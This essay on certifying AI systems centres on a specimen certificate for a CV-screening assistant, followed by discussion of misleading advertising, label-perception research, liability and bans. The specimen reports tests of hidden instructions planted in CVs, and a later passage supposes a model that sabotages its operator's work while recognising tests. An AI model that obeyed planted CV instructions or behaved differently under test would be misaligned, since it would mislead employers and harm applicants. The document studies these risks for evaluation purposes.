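| What we do not certify | That the top 30 are the best applicants, or that the assistant complies with the EU AI Act. |
| Issued by | A private certifier (name and address), on 1 December 2026. The firm paid us. We chose the test cases. |
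| System | Model snapshot of 1 October 2026, instruction file 17, text extractor 2.4, recruiter screen 4.3. |
| Conditions | One vacancy at a time, with up to 500 applicants. Trained recruiters make every decision. |
| Test | We reran 1,600 past vacancies from 12 employers and examined one top-30 applicant from each. An applicant belongs in the top 30 if a plain version of her CV ranks there on average over five runs. She drops out if the CV she actually sent does not rank there. |
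| Results | 24 of 1,600 dropped out (1.5%; at 97.5% confidence, at most 2.2%). Plain CVs: 14 of 1,360. AI-polished CVs: 10 of 240, too few to show a rate below 5% for these alone. |
| Changes of name | Man's to woman's: 7 of 400 dropped out. Woman's to man's: 6 of 400. English to Polish: 9 of 400. Polish to English: 7 of 400. |
| Attacks | We tried 60 ways of hiding instructions in a CV, and 3 raised the score. New tricks may work more often. |
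| Not tested | Other names; age; disability; jobs outside offices; any use after hiring. |
| Expires | On 30 June 2027 or after 50,000 applications, whichever comes first. |
| Void if | Anyone changes the model, instructions or software; monitoring raises an alarm; or more than half of applicants say in the quarterly survey that they polished their CVs with AI. |
| If void | Recruiters read every application themselves. |
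| For applicants | You may ask the employer which version ranked you, and compare it with the register. |

The certifier used the results to set the limit of one half on the share of AI-polished CVs. At 97.5% confidence, the failure rate is at most 1.7% for plain CVs and 7.5% for AI-polished ones, so an equal mix fails at most about 4.6% of the time. The survey is necessary because no program can reliably identify AI-polished CVs.

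Employers will be most disappointed by the entry stating that nobody checked whether the top 30 are the best applicants. The test shows only that presentation and chance rarely deprive an applicant of the place the assistant would otherwise give her, so an assistant that consistently preferred the wrong people could pass.

### The same results, overstated

Suppose the firm turns this certificate into an advertisement. The left column contains its full text.

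| Advertisement | Fault |
|---|---|
| "EU-certified… | A private body issued the certificate, which has no effect under the AI Act. |
| …fair AI… | The fairness tests covered two kinds of name change and nothing else. |
| …for every role. | The tests covered English CVs for office jobs. |
| 98.5% accurate. | This is the share of applicants who kept their place, not the share whom the assistant ranked correctly. It also omits the margin of error. |
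| Never overlooks a strong candidate. | The certificate records 24 applicants who lost their place, and nobody measured who was strong. |
| Built on an independently audited model. | The audit covered the developer's procedures, not this configuration. |
| Certified 2026. | A buyer in 2028 cannot see that the certificate has expired or which version it covered. |
| Limitations on our website." | Readers see the claim without its conditions. |

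Most of these phrases have some basis in fact, so a certifier who checks only for outright lies would miss them. The certifier's contract with the firm should require the certifier's approval of any advertisement that mentions the certificate, and let the certifier withdraw the certificate if the firm misuses it.

### How people read marks and labels

One objection to careful wording is that readers ignore it and take any mark as a guarantee. Research on the CE marking gives this some support. In *Product Safety and Consumers*, a survey for OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, only 22% of about 5,000 adults picked the correct meaning of the mark, and 45% said they did not know what it meant. Yet 36% said they would look for it when buying electrical appliances. A parent in a focus group would buy a marked product because it "has been tested and passed European safety checks".

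For many products, nobody outside the manufacturer has tested anything. Buyers can't easily tell, because a self-declared mark usually looks the same as one backed by an outside check, according to Business Companion, a British guide to trading law. The consumer organisation ANEC (2026) wants to take the mark off products and keep it only in digital form, because people often mistake it for a safety or quality label.

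The mistake matters because some marked products are dangerous. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) reports that about 800 products covered by the marking have to leave the European market each year because they are unsafe or unhealthy. Nemko, a testing company, describes an industry survey in which 85 of 120 self-declared products failed laboratory safety tests. Testing companies would gain from more outside testing, but a 71% failure rate is hard to explain by that interest alone.

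Officials have encouraged the public to read the mark this way. The European Commission wrote in a staff paper (2008) that where the rules concern safety, a product that legitimately carries the mark "is safe".

AI labels can also raise trust without giving any evidence of performance. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job through a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation. Among 128 people, the label raised the intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment with 232 people, a label that also listed seven principles raised trust more than the plain one. In a study of 846 British participants that also covered music recommendations, the label raised the intention to use the system by about half a point. Participants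 learned nothing about how often the system made mistakes.

Scharowski and colleagues found a similar effect in 302 Swiss adults. Their average trust in AI for hiring, loans or medical diagnosis rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 once they heard the system had a label. The same people gave both ratings, with no comparison group, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Tausch and colleagues told some of their 520 participants that a reliable agency had certified an investment program as unbiased, and others that a proof showed it would respect their preferences. Neither message had much effect on trust. Whether the investment succeeded or failed mattered far more. One possible reason the other two experiments found a larger effect is that they used a label about trustworthiness and then asked about trust. Together, the studies suggest that a label can raise trust before people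 have used a system, and that people rely more on results once they have some.

The evidence on qualifications is mixed, perhaps partly because of where they are placed. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) randomly showed 2,239 people different labels for a fish oil supplement. Large trials have found that such supplements do not prevent heart disease, but 53.9% of people who saw a label with no health claim thought the supplement was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. The figure was 62.5% with "supports heart health" on the front. It was 60.3% with "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and a note on the back that the research was not conclusive, so the note made little difference, if any.

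Disclaimers do not stop sellers from making bold claims either. The review *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice* cites a finding that supplements with the US regulator's disclaimer made 7.4 claims on average, against 5.5 for those without. US law requires the disclaimer for certain kinds of claim, so this doesn't show that the disclaimer encourages claims.

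Even a prominent warning may change people's opinion of a model more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people. Labels warning that a chatbot tends to flatter its users slightly lowered trust in it but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people.

Auditors have long complained that the public expects too much of them, so company audits provide another test. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) compared a bare audit opinion with one that explained the auditor's responsibilities. German readers of the longer version misunderstood those responsibilities just as much. A study in Bangladesh, *Does the Amended Audit Report Minimize the Audit Expectation Gap?*, found that a later version of the report corrected several misunderstandings, including about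 fraud, but created a new one about the auditor's responsibility for other information.

Short, specific explanations have done better. Many Americans wrongly believe that their drug regulator, the FDA, approves only extremely effective drugs, or only drugs without serious side effects. A national randomised trial, summarised in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, found that brief explanations of the remaining uncertainties led people to make better choices. Cherla found that decisions shifted by 14.6 percentage points when people learned that a drug's approval rested on an indirect measure not shown to predict a real benefit.

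Schwartz and Woloshin's Drug Facts Box is a one-page table of how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug. They report that most consumers understand it and make better decisions with it, though they part-own a company founded to produce such summaries. In the OPSS survey, more people knew what specific labels meant than knew what the CE marking meant. The figures were 48% for the warning that a toy is unsuitable for young children and 44% for the fire label on furniture. The toy label includes a picture of a child, which helps people understand it.

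So the objection is right about logos and small print but too pessimistic about a few clear figures beside the claim. The specimen therefore has no logo, and its limits come in the first two rows. Pfeuffer tested a traffic-light label for AI products in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, but a coloured grade would not be much better than a logo here, because a single colour for the assistant would hide the difference between plain and AI-polished CVs.

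None of these studies tested a certificate like the specimen, and a recruiter may read more carefully than a shopper. A certifier can test this cheaply by showing a draft to a hundred recruiters and asking whether it means that the assistant picks the best applicants. If a third of them say yes, the wording needs to change.

### Certifying only the easy cases

A provider allowed to choose its own conditions will tend to choose ones in which its product does well. The Windows 2000 certificate, for example, assumed friendly users. The specimen can be criticised for the same reason, because it leaves out two-column CVs, on which the assistant used to fail 20% of the time.

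Firms may be more tempted to seek a certificate, however narrow, once certificates become common. In the British experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who saw a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. The researchers told participants that the second system had no label, which buyers would not always notice, but firms that expect this effect still have a reason to get certified.

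The best protection is for someone other than the provider to set a minimum scope. For recruitment tools, this could include every common CV layout, several groups of applicants and at least one kind of attack. A provider could leave out a case only if someone else handles it properly, as recruiters do with the two-column CVs in the specimen.

The certificate should also give the share of cases it leaves out. Two-column CVs made up 5% of applications at the bank but 20% at the design agency, so the certificate would be much less useful to the agency. If the agency knew this, it could refuse to buy the product until the firm repaired its text extractor.

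### Liability

A certificate could also harm the public if it protected a firm from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter that burst during an operation, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred the patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the same court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer. The rulings differed mainly because the statute on devices expressly overrides state requirements and the statute on drugs does not. Lawmakers who create a certificate for AI can therefore decide whether it protects anyone from lawsuits.

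European law protects providers less, as Jacobs and colleagues warn those who rely on the CE marking. Under the EU's new liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, meeting legal requirements is a defence only if those requirements caused the defect. If a product breaches mandatory safety rules, the court presumes it is defective.

An exact certificate can help a claimant, because it records what the firm promised and when the promise ended. If an employer goes on using the assistant after an alarm, a rejected applicant's lawyer can point to the date. The specimen's last row is there because firms may use the exclusions to pass the blame to employers, or applicants, like many of the PIP claimants, may lack proof of which version they dealt with.

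### Whether a narrow claim is any use

A claim can be true but so narrow that it is almost useless, such as "The assistant passed on 400 CVs in March". The specimen is more useful because an employer can apply the separate rates to its own mix of CVs, compare two products on the same measure and see when to stop relying on the result.

People seem to want this kind of information. Some of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees complained that the label lacked any measure of accuracy and feared it would lead to "blind trust". But interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) warned that technical labels can be off-putting, and figures may have that effect on some people. A certifier can reduce that problem by giving counts, such as 24 of 1,600, and putting the formulas in the register.

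The certificate is less useful to applicants than to employers, because applicants can't choose another assistant. It may help them complain, but it won't improve their chances of getting an interview.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose models. A finding that four testers got no help with a cyberattack in 20 days is useful to a government deciding whether to investigate further. But the recruitment firm can't use it to judge how the model handles CVs, however the certificate is worded.

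### The case for refusing

The best argument for refusing to issue a certificate is that it would mislead people even if every sentence in it were correct. People want to know whether a system is safe or fair, which the evidence cannot show. If the certifier issues a narrower statement, many will read it as the broader one, and the certifier knows this from decades of experience with the CE marking. Those readers might have been more careful without a certificate.

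This is a good reason to keep certificates away from people who will see only a badge. It is weaker for the recruitment assistant, because the firm will advertise with or without a certificate, and an employer who has the specimen can at least check the advertisement against it. The argument succeeds when the likely misreading could cause grave harm and better evidence is unavailable, and an authority then has to rely on something other than a certificate. An example is a promise that a model will not sabotage its operator's work, if that model recognises nearly every test.

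Regulators can ban a use of AI without knowing how often the system fails, and few people will mistake a ban for an endorsement. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so regulators don't have to decide how accurate such a system should be. Bans suit uses that would be unacceptable even if the system worked perfectly, or whose failures nobody could repair. But bans also stop good systems, so a ban on all recruitment tools would be hard to justify when human recruiters also make mistakes.

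A licence lets an authority set conditions before use and tighten them later, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The authority needs enough skilled staff, and people can still misread a licence. Cancer patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* variously took FDA approval to mean that a drug was "safe and effective", that it "helps most people" or that it was better than the standard treatment. People would probably form similar beliefs about a licensed powerful model, so the authority should publish what it did not check.

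With liability, nobody has to predict how a system will fail, because the firm pays for whatever harm it causes. But this works only if the victims can find out what happened and the firm can pay. PIP, for example, became insolvent. Rejected job applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, and in *Meister* (2012) the EU's Court of Justice held that they have no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information may count against the employer. The new product liability rules do not cover discrimination, so applicants have to sue under equality law, and the defendant is usually the employer.

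The threat of damages comes too late for a harm that could bankrupt any developer. An authority should forbid developers from giving an untrustworthy agent control of a hospital's network, or allow it only with safeguards that work whatever the model does.
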